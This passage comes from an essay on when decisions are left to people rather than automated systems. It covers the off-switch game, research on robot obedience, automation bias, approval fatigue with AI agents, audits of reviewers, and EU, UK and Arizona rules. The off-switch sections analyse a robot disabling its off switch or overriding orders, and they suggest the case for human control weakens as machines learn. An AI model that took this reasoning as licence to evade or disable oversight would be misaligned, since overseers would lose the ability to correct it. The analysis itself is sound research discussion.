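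The statements are useful as assurances only if they make each side more confident about the other. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the 2026 agreement, and that they have not settled which operations count as major. Communication during a crisis might help more. In September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A government that receives a strange warning could then ask the other about it, provided someone answers within minutes.

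Hayes (2026), in *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, proposes that nuclear-armed states also share their procedures for avoiding and handling early-warning errors. Each state would then see how its rivals check an alarm before their leaders have to decide, which it could not learn from a general promise to keep humans in control.

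## Why leave the choice to a person?

A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control assumes that a person should make the decision. That assumption needs a reason, because a president with ten minutes to judge an alarm may do no better than a machine. One possible reason is that people know something the system doesn't. Another is that they don't yet know what they will want and need to keep their options open until they find out. Or having the choice may matter to them in itself, whatever they decide. An institution that relies on one of these reasons has to give the choice to someone it applies to, who may not be the person reviewing the case.

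### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examine what a person might know by describing a game between a person and a robot. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. The person can recognise a good action when the robot proposes one, but can't write down a complete description of what they value. The robot is considering an action and has three options:

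- Act at once. This bypasses the person, for example by disabling the off switch.
- Switch itself off, which is worth zero.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose, as with the contract, that the action is worth 100 to the person with probability 0.6 and −80 with probability 0.4. The person knows which, but the robot doesn't. Acting at once is worth 28 on average. A person who never makes mistakes will allow the action only if it is good, so asking is worth 60 on average (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0). The robot gains 32 by asking, which is the average loss from the bad actions the person would stop. Checking the contract was worth 54 instead of 60 only because waiting reduced the contract's value by a tenth.

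Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by asking a person who makes no mistakes, and that it always gains if it is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad. As with quasi-option value, the gain comes from information, since the person's answer is evidence of what they value. Such a robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because the person would press it only if the action were bad, and stopping would then serve the robot's goal.

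Waiting helps only because the person has a reason for pressing the switch. If lightning had a 50% chance of disabling the robot, waiting would be worth half of 28, and the robot should act immediately. A robot that treated the person as another random hazard would also decide not to wait.

### When the person makes mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give the person some probability of choosing the worse option. If that probability is e, asking is worth

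0.6 × (1 − e) × 100 − 0.4 × e × 80 = 60 − 92e.

With a 10% error rate, asking is worth about 51, far more than acting. The two are equal when the error rate e is 32/92, or about 35%, and beyond that asking is no longer worthwhile. If the person decides by tossing a coin, the value of asking falls to 14, the same as with lightning.

The kind of mistake matters too, and Wängberg and colleagues let the person's error rate differ between good and bad actions. Someone who allows every action leaves the robot with the same 28 it would have had by acting without asking, so their review does no harm beyond the time it takes. But if they block more than about 53% of good actions, asking is worse than acting, even if they also stop every bad one.

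Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution, the gain from asking is

variance × responsiveness − size of the average value × probability of an override.

The variance measures how unsure the robot is. Responsiveness is how much the person's probability of allowing the action increases as the action's value rises, averaged over the values it might have. An override is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The term after the minus sign is what the robot would lose if overrides were random. Asking the person is therefore worthwhile when the robot is unsure and the person's decisions depend closely enough on what they value.

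### Why certainty removes the reason to ask

Suppose the robot becomes more confident that its action is good, while the possible gain and loss stay at 100 and 80.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a faultless person | Highest error rate at which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28 | 60 | 35% |
| 90% | 82 | 90 | 8% |
| 99% | 98.2 | 99 | 0.8% |
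| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0% |

A robot that is certain which choice is right gains nothing by asking even a faultless person, because it already knows the answer. If the person might make a mistake, the robot does worse by asking than by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

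In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making a robot doubt everything. Extra doubt made the robot more willing to ask but less useful, because it became worse at working out which action to propose. The loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### A robot that has learned enough

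A robot that asks often will learn from the answers and move down the table. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step, uses the orders to work out what the person values, and then either obeys or does something else. They prove that unless the person is perfectly rational, a robot acting on the best possible estimate of those values does better than one that always obeys. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. People who made more mistakes gained more from a disobedient robot in the long run, although the robot took longer to learn what they wanted.

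It is sometimes good for a robot to disobey a person. Milli and colleagues think a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. Disobedience is dangerous, though, because a robot can be just as confident when its model of the person is wrong as when the model is right.

Suppose a program that books travel assumes customers care only about price and journey time. A customer orders a train ticket because the train pollutes less, even though the flight is cheaper and faster. No weighting of price and time could justify that order, so the program treats it as a mistake and books the flight. In the simulations, robots whose models left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant preferences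 obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Including too many possible preferences is therefore safer than including too few.

A robot can also test its model before relying on it. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders and work out, for each order separately, which preferences would best explain it. If the model is adequate, those preferences should nearly always make the order the best choice. The travel program would fail this test with the train ticket. A robot that stayed obedient after failing the test did better than an untested one when its model left something out, and just as well when it didn't. However, the simulated people made simple, random mistakes, and real people's mistakes may be harder to distinguish from unusual preferences.

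The figures in the table give another reason to lean towards obedience. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that its action is good and the person is wrong 5% of the time. By the robot's own estimate, asking loses about 4. If the robot is overconfident and the true probability is 60%, asking gains about 27. Asking is therefore the better policy if the chance that the robot is this overconfident is more than about 13%. A robot that reasoned perfectly would already have included that chance in its estimate, so the argument is for designers who can't be sure that their robot reasons perfectly.

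These replies don't protect the off switch in every case. In the game, the robot can learn what the person values only from their decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Asking the person out of caution also does harm if they really are a poor judge.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. That seems reasonable while designers can't tell whether a robot's confidence is well founded. But it rests the case for human control on the machines' limitations, so that case weakens as machines learn more about people.

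### Choosing before you know what you want

The person in the off-switch game already knows whether the action is good. Sometimes nobody knows yet, because the answer depends on what the person will want later. Suppose a patient can have either an operation or medicine, and is equally likely to have either of two attitudes a month from now.

| What the patient turns out to want | Operation | Medicine |
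|---|---|---|
| To get the treatment over with | 10 | 4 |
| To avoid surgery | 2 | 8 |

Committing to either treatment today is worth 6 on average. Keeping both available for a month is worth 9, because the patient will choose the operation in one case and the medicine in the other. Asking the patient to decide today would not produce the extra 3, because the patient doesn't know yet either. A delay that made every result a third less valuable would cancel the gain.

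The economist David Kreps developed the theory of this "preference for flexibility" in 1979. He considered how someone would rank menus, or sets of options to choose from later. In the standard theory, a menu is worth only as much as its best item, so a patient who slightly prefers the operation today should not mind losing the medicine. Kreps made the weaker assumptions that adding an option never makes a menu worse, and that if an option adds nothing to a small menu, it also adds nothing to a larger one that contains the small one.

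He proved that people who meet these conditions rank menus as if they were unsure of their own future tastes. The value of a menu is then

the sum, over every possible future taste, of the value of the best option on the menu for someone with that taste.

These values already reflect how likely each taste is. In the example, the operation contributes 5 and the medicine contributes 4, which makes 9.

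The possible tastes can be inferred from how the person ranks menus, so nobody has to list them in advance. A system can therefore respect someone's wish for flexibility without predicting what they will want, as long as it doesn't remove options that they would give something up to keep. This reason for leaving the choice to a person also weakens less than the off-switch argument as the machine improves. Even with complete information about the patient's present wishes, there would still be reason to wait if those wishes were likely to change.

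Having more options can be worse. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022), an essay on the speed of automated decisions, mentions apps that temporarily block people's internet access to help them escape distraction. People who install these apps prefer to have fewer options. The delay also has to last long enough for a person's wishes to become clear. Holding a payment for an hour may reveal a scam, but it will rarely change what an honest customer wants to buy.

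### Paying to make the choice oneself

People might want to make a decision themselves even if someone else would choose equally well. This is hard to test, because people who choose for themselves usually also get results they like better.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) tested whether people value control beyond the payoffs it brings. In their experiment, whoever held the decision right chose a project and how much effort to put into it, and the result also affected someone else. The researchers separately measured what the possible payoffs were worth to participants, and found that most gave up more to keep control than the payoffs could explain. Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, report similar results from France and Japan. They tested independence from others, power over others and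 self-reliance as possible motives, and only self-reliance had a significant effect.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, used a simpler design with 1,422 people online. Participants first chose ten times between two lotteries. One stayed the same each time, paying 600 points with a 25% chance and 1,600 with a 75% chance. The other paid 600 or a larger prize with equal chances, and the researchers adjusted the larger prize to find the amount that made the two lotteries equally attractive to each participant.

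Participants then decided whether to choose between the two lotteries themselves or let an anonymous stranger do it. The price of choosing varied over ten rounds, and in some rounds choosing earned a bonus instead. Because participants liked both lotteries equally, someone who cared only about the payoff would never have paid to choose or given up a bonus to avoid choosing.

Of the participants, 53.8% were willing to pay to choose for themselves, on average about 14% of the lottery's expected value. Another 27.1% would pay an average of about 9% to have the stranger choose, and 19.1% would pay nothing either way. Averaged over all participants, the right to choose was worth 5% of the expected value. Errors in finding the point of indifference don't seem to explain this premium, since it was 5.6% among the roughly half of participants whose answers were most consistent.

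The average price participants would pay to choose for themselves fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss instead of a stranger, although 46.7% would still pay. People therefore seem to care partly about who would decide in their place. That fits poorly with Ferreira and colleagues' finding that independence from others was not a significant motive, though the tasks differed. Freundt and colleagues also can't rule out that participants disliked leaving the result to chance, since they couldn't predict the stranger's choice either.

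People also hold on to decisions that another agent would make better. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments on hiring and forecasting in which participants delegated too little to both an AI agent and a human one, even after learning that the agents performed better. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. The paper suggests that apparent distrust of algorithms may largely be a wish to keep the decision.

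These experiments support human review less than they first appear to, because the participants were paying to make their own choices. When a bank's software passes a payment to the fraud team, a stranger decides instead of a machine, and the customer still doesn't get to choose. If people dislike having a stranger choose for them more than they dislike a coin toss, and would rather delegate to an AI than to a person, the value they place on choosing may even count slightly against human review. This is only a guess, since being stopped by a fraud team is very different from having a stranger pick a lottery. The bank can justify the review by what the reviewer knows, but not by the value of choosing, since the customer makes no choice.

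### What speed does to the people being judged

Deferral does give the customer time, and time may help even someone who doesn't make the final decision. Susser distinguishes four aspects of speed in automated decisions:

- Duration, or how long a judgement takes. A message that threatens to kill someone may be a joke between friends about a surprise party, but a filter that decides instantly will never see the later messages that make this clear.
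- Timing, or whether the system steps in before or after an act. Fast software can block a payment or a post before it goes through, so prevention may become the default without anyone deciding that it should.
- Frequency, or how often the system judges people. Credit bureaus once updated people's scores about once a month, but now adjust them constantly, which leaves borrowers less time to notice a mistake and make up for it.
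- Lived time, or how people experience all this. They need time to understand a decision before they can learn from it or challenge it.

Automating a decision can also save less time than it first appears to. Susser points out that social media companies saved time by automating moderation, but the software made so many mistakes that they then had to build slow appeals processes. This moved the work to a later stage, after users had already lost their posts.

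Susser doesn't argue that slower is always better. A defendant in jail benefits from a quick trial, and someone applying for a loan or a visa usually wants a fast answer. The essay is a philosophical argument supported by examples, so it doesn't measure how much time people need. It does show that a delay can help a reviewer without helping the person under review. If a decision waits three weeks in a queue and then takes effect without notice, that person has no time to respond.

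### Whose choice does a delay keep open?

Slow decisions can be a privilege. Susser cites a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* investigation of a Facebook system called XCheck. When the company's software flagged an ordinary user's post as a rule violation, it could remove the post immediately. If the user was a politician or a celebrity, the post usually stayed up while better-trained staff reviewed it. Similarly, when borrowers have poor credit, some car lenders install devices that can disable the car as soon as a payment is late. Borrowers with better credit get time to catch up.

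For other people, the delay itself is a burden. The political theorist Elizabeth Cohen, whom Susser discusses, argues that making one citizen wait longer than another to vote treats the first person's time as less valuable. Waiting helps celebrities on Facebook because their posts stay up in the meantime, but someone waiting for a welfare payment goes without the money. Whether a delay favours the person affected therefore depends largely on what applies while the decision is pending.

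In terms of Kreps's menus, a delay can preserve one side's flexibility while reducing the other's. When the New Zealand bank held Antonio's $500,000 over a weekend, its menu stayed the same because it could still pay or refuse on Monday, but Antonio's shrank because he could no longer buy the gold at Friday's exchange rate. Similarly, a driverless car that stops in a junction keeps every route open for its operator while blocking one for an ambulance.

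The off-switch game leaves out this conflict because its only person both makes the decision and lives with the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention adding a second person as a possible extension. Suppose an official decides whether to approve someone's benefit claim. The official is blamed for every bad approval but never for a wrongful refusal, so the official's safest course is to refuse everything. Asking that official is worth zero, even if the official knows exactly which claims are good, while acting without asking is still worth 28. Better training wouldn't help, because the official makes no mistakes about the facts.

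An institution can also involve people in its decisions without giving the people affected any more control. Drawing on Virginia Eubanks's work, Susser describes Indiana's attempt to automate welfare enrolment. Caseworkers had previously helped applicants through a complicated process. Applicants lost that help when the new system sent them to call centres. The contract measured how fast call centre staff responded but not how accurate their decisions were, so staff had an incentive to close cases early.

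Letting the affected person decide whenever the risk is mainly theirs can fail, because a customer who is being scammed may be as poor a judge of the payment as the toddler is of the car. When a bank rang a customer about an AUD$300,000 transfer, he confirmed the details, though the payment was to a scammer. A bank can still give customers more of a choice without releasing every payment they confirm. If Antonio's bank had told him on Friday why it was suspicious, he could have sent his evidence then, cancelled the purchase, or looked for another way to pay before the price moved.

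## Do people use the time that a delay gives them?

When a bank holds a payment until Monday, the reviewer might ring the customer, look up the dealer and reconsider the software's fraud score, or might just glance at the score and agree with it. The customer waits just as long and a person makes the decision either way, but only the first kind of review is likely to catch a mistake by the software.

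Researchers have begun to measure which of the two happens, and a few have varied how much time people get. Most of these experiments are short and online, so they are better evidence of how people react to a machine's advice than of how a fraud team works over a whole week.

### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes two forms. People may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, or they may follow wrong advice. For example, someone reviewing a held payment may check an unusual amount that the software flagged but miss a changed account number. They may also release the payment just because the software recommends it.

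An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

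Later studies also find automation bias, but their figures differ widely, partly because they count different things. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which counts only cases where an expert was right alone but switched to a wrong answer because of the AI. Overall, the experts did better with the AI than without it.

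The rate was far higher in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions. Tutors who saw a wrong AI label gave a wrong answer 66% of the time, and members of the public did so 75.5% of the time. Those figures include mistakes people would have made anyway, although a control group without AI suggestions did significantly better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used an identification task that most people could get right alone. Its statistical model predicts that US Army cadets at West Point would follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public.

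Professional reviewers may check more carefully than many experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had little reason to check carefully. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their usual work.

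But expertise doesn't remove the problem, as the radiologists show. Trust in the AI also matters. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) found that doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when they had high trust in it, and 8% when their trust was lower. But doctors with low trust also rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses they had initially disagreed with, compared with 40% otherwise.

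In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort. A fraud team that can release a payment with one click but must complete a form to block it has the same incentive to agree when the software recommends release.

### Approving the same thing again and again

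Repetition makes careful review harder. Suppose an AI agent asks its user to approve 200 actions in one afternoon, and two of them are harmful. Reading each request for 30 seconds would take an hour and 40 minutes. A user who approves everything without reading is right 99% of the time, and may not find out about the two harmful actions until later, if at all.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents handling users' files, and found that the way users reviewed the agent's actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often by turning on "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). Some did so because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. The reports can't show how often approval works, because people rarely report a mistake they caught in time.

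In 31 of the cases, the request contained too little information for the user. For example, an agent may ask to run a file called "setup.py". The command looks routine but doesn't show what the file contains, so a user who approves it permits whatever is inside. A longer delay would not help a user who sees only the command. The user would need to see which files the action could change or delete.

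Even a clear request may be misleading when an agent works in many steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is about requests that look acceptable alone but complete a forbidden sequence. An agent might ask to read a customer list, then write a summary, then email a file to an outside address. Someone who judges only the last request may not realise that the file contains the list.

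### What happens when researchers change the time

A pause is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make people think. Doctors and pilots used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" this way long before AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they first had to consider why it might be wrong. But people often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome.

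Srinivasan and Thomason tested the effect of time without adding any information. Members of the public with a university degree answered 30 science questions, each with two possible answers. They chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI out of ten. The AI was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the participants by themselves.

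Each group had 30 people. In one group, whenever someone's trust was above eight, the program showed the AI's answer and made the person wait ten seconds before choosing. This reduced how often people accepted wrong answers and improved their final accuracy. In another group, whenever someone's trust was below five, the program showed the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before giving the advice. That wait did not make people noticeably better at deciding when to follow the AI.

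The most likely explanation is that people could use the first pause to compare the AI's answer with their own, but had nothing new to consider during the second. But the two pauses also came at different levels of trust, and only the second was meant to stop people from rejecting good advice, so the comparison doesn't prove that the position of the pause made the difference.

The experiment also did not test a pause on every question, and people might start to ignore a pause that they saw all day. Another experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason provides some evidence of this. In it, the AI gave reasons why its own answer might be wrong, and these helped more when they appeared only at moments of high trust than when they appeared every time.

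A short review that includes a good objection may help more than a long one that gives the reviewer no new evidence. When people used a real language model, those with high trust switched to its wrong answers 56.4% of the time if they saw only its answer and confidence, and 42.4% of the time if they also saw an argument for the other option.

Other researchers have delayed the advice itself. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot for writing or advice, and its replies started after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay made no difference to how people used the chatbot, such as how many requests they sent. But people with the two-second delay rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did. Many people took a long wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating,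 although the delay was artificial.

This is a reason for caution about making a system look slow. If a fraud program takes 20 seconds to display its recommendation, a reviewer might take it more seriously for no good reason. But people don't always trust slow systems more. The title of a 2020 paper, *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, gives the opposite result. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that longer waits did not detectably improve users' votes on answers they watched being written. Long waits made users less likely to ask another question.

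*Worth the Wait?* also found that people judged an answer more harshly when it appeared all at once than when it appeared gradually. None of these studies of slow answers tested whether people got better at spotting mistakes, which is what a reviewer needs to do.

Less time does seem to make people lean on the machine more. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathologists a time limit for half the images, and measured reliance as

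change from the expert's first estimate ÷ (that change + remaining distance from the AI's estimate).

A reliance of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert fully adopted its estimate. An expert who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a reliance of 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it. The limit did not make automation bias more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger.

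More time does not always reduce reliance on AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took 0.44 standard deviations longer when more was at stake. They also accepted more wrong advice, though this second finding was only a trend. Still, people who take a decision seriously may spend the extra time persuading themselves that the AI is right.

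In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took much longer to respond when the AI's explanation was extremely persuasive, but they were no more accurate. Explanations led people to follow the AI more often, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

### How to tell whether a review is real

Companies often report how many decisions a person has reviewed. Stripe, a payments company, says that each week it merges more than 1,300 code changes made by AI agents, after human review. That figure shows people are involved, but not how carefully they review the changes.

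*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (September 2026), proposes ways to find out whether people use the time that a delay gives them. Hsu once led a US bank regulator. The paper sorts AI agents into five tiers of autonomy, from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every important action. At T3, the agent does the whole task and asks for help only when it is unsure or a predefined warning sign appears.

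A bank can't classify an agent as T2 just because its software has an approve button. If the records show that people approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, whatever its settings are. They suggest checking how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether the screen shows what an action will affect. The bank should also plant errors among the proposals and block any that reviewers approve, so that the errors do no harm.

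Approval time is the easiest of these to collect. Nobody can read a ten-page file in three seconds, so very quick approvals are strong evidence that there was no real review. Slow approvals are weaker evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have been away or may have been reading a persuasive explanation of the wrong answer. An average can also hide very quick approvals. If someone approves 90 payments in two seconds each and spends nearly ten minutes on each of another ten, the average is about a minute.

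The rejection rate is also hard to interpret. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments and 20 are wrong. A perfect reviewer would reject those 20. A reviewer who rejected 20 at random would have the same rejection rate but would usually catch none of the wrong payments. A low rate may mean the reviewers are careless or the agent is good. Edits are slightly more informative, because a useful correction requires some knowledge of the case, but a reviewer can also make trivial edits to look busy.

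Planted errors avoid this difficulty because the bank knows which proposals are wrong, but testing a reviewer this way can take a long time. To be 95% confident that a reviewer catches more than 95% of such errors, the bank would have to plant 59 and see the reviewer catch them all. If it planted one error in every 100 payments and the reviewer handled 30 payments an hour, that would take nearly 200 hours. The bank could get an answer sooner by testing a whole team together or by accepting a rougher estimate. Catching only ten of the first 20 errors would already show that a reviewer has a problem.

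The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A reviewer may easily spot a payment with an extra zero but miss a familiar supplier with a new account number. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, reviewers may become more alert, which helps the bank's customers but makes the test a poor guide to how reviewers behave without it.

Hsu and colleagues did not test any reviewers. They don't give a minimum approval time or catch rate, and they say such thresholds need trials in real workplaces. They also don't know whether reviewers who do well on planted errors respond better to unusual cases in practice. Staff would need protection from being punished over their results, since an employee who fears punishment for every miss could reject anything doubtful and delay many honest customers.

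An agent at T3 needs a different test because the person is not always watching. Hsu and colleagues would measure whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, how long the person takes to respond, and how much longer they need to understand the situation well enough to take control. They would also record what the agent does during the delay. When a robotaxi is in a junction, a quick acknowledgement helps little if the operator needs another five minutes to work out where the car is.

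### Four rules that involve a person

Lawmakers have tried to guarantee human involvement in several ways. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Arizona's HB 2175 covers health insurers' denials on medical grounds. A 2024 UK rule lets banks delay payments when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

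| Rule | Who decides | How long review may take | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A person at the organisation, if the individual asks for one | Normally a month to respond to the request | The automated decision may already apply |
| AI Act Article 14 | People assigned to oversee the system | No set time | Depends on the system, but overseers must be able to stop it safely |
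| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | The law sets no minimum | The insurer can't issue the denial, but the patient has no approval either |
| UK payment delays | The bank | Until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order | The money stays in the customer's account |

Article 22 allows fully automated decisions in some circumstances, for example when they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly agreed. In those two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. This is closer to an appeal than a deferral. Someone whose loan application is automatically refused can ask for a person to look at it again, but doesn't have the loan in the meantime.

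The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it "in a safe state". The article therefore gives people the power to intervene, but in most cases it doesn't require the system to wait for them.

The one clear exception is remote identification of people from their faces or other biometric data, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can drop this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider two checks disproportionate. Those are some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm. A second check also helps less if both people see the same persuasive match score, because they may make the same mistake.

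Article 14 doesn't apply yet, so nobody can say how well it works. In 2026 the European Union set its start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

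Arizona's law comes closest to requiring real judgement. The medical director must review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. But the law sets no minimum time for this review, so a director could still sign a long list of denials in an afternoon. It has applied only since July 2026, so there has been little time to gather evidence about its effects. The law doesn't require this review for approvals, which makes sense for patients, since a wrongful denial may deprive them of treatment.

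The UK rule is the only one of the four with a firm limit on how long a hold can last. A bank normally has to complete a payment by the end of the next business day, and the rule allows up to three more business days. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and what information it needs. The customer may then supply a fact that neither the software nor the reviewer had, which is a better use of the time than a longer review of the same fraud score.

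To find out whether the delays work, a regulator would need to know how many held payments turned out to be scams, how many were legitimate, and what the reviewer learned during the hold. A count of delayed payments would show only how often banks use the power. Similarly, the number of people who asked for human review under Article 22 doesn't show whether the reviewer did more than confirm the computer's decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that the value of human oversight in general depends on the person doing it.

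### Better reviews or fewer of them?

This evidence could mean that reviewers fail because of the conditions they work in. They see too many requests with too little information, and agreeing is easier than objecting. An organisation could fix much of this by asking reviewers for their own view before showing them the software's, adding an argument against the recommendation, and making it as easy to block a payment as to release one. The weaker automation bias among experts doing familiar work and the ten-second pause both support this reading.

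The other reading is that careful attention is scarce, and no interface will make someone read 200 similar requests properly. If so, the organisation should defer fewer decisions and protect people by other means, such as spending limits or reversible actions. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent that acts alone but has a well-tested safe state may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person. Card companies already let software approve or decline payments under preset rules within milliseconds.

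For repetitive approvals, the second reading is better supported. The experiments that improved review used a few dozen decisions at most, so there is little evidence that their methods would still work with hundreds of requests a day. Fewer requests would also make the first approach more practical. The user with 200 requests could spend the same hour and 40 minutes on the 20 most dangerous ones, at five minutes each.

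The case for cutting reviews is weaker when a mistake is irreversible and the reviewer can get information that the software lacks. Even a mediocre review can then be worth its cost. In the earlier payment example, where the software has an 8% error rate, each decision involves $1,000 and a review costs $20, the reviewer needs to catch only a quarter of the software's errors to break even, provided they add none of their own and the wait does no harm. The very experienced radiologists caught at least that share of the AI's errors, but the inexperienced ones caught less.

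An organisation can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some. If the reviewers miss nearly all of them, removing the review loses very little protection. But the payments would be no safer without it, so the bank would still need another safeguard, such as a lower limit on how much the software can send by itself.
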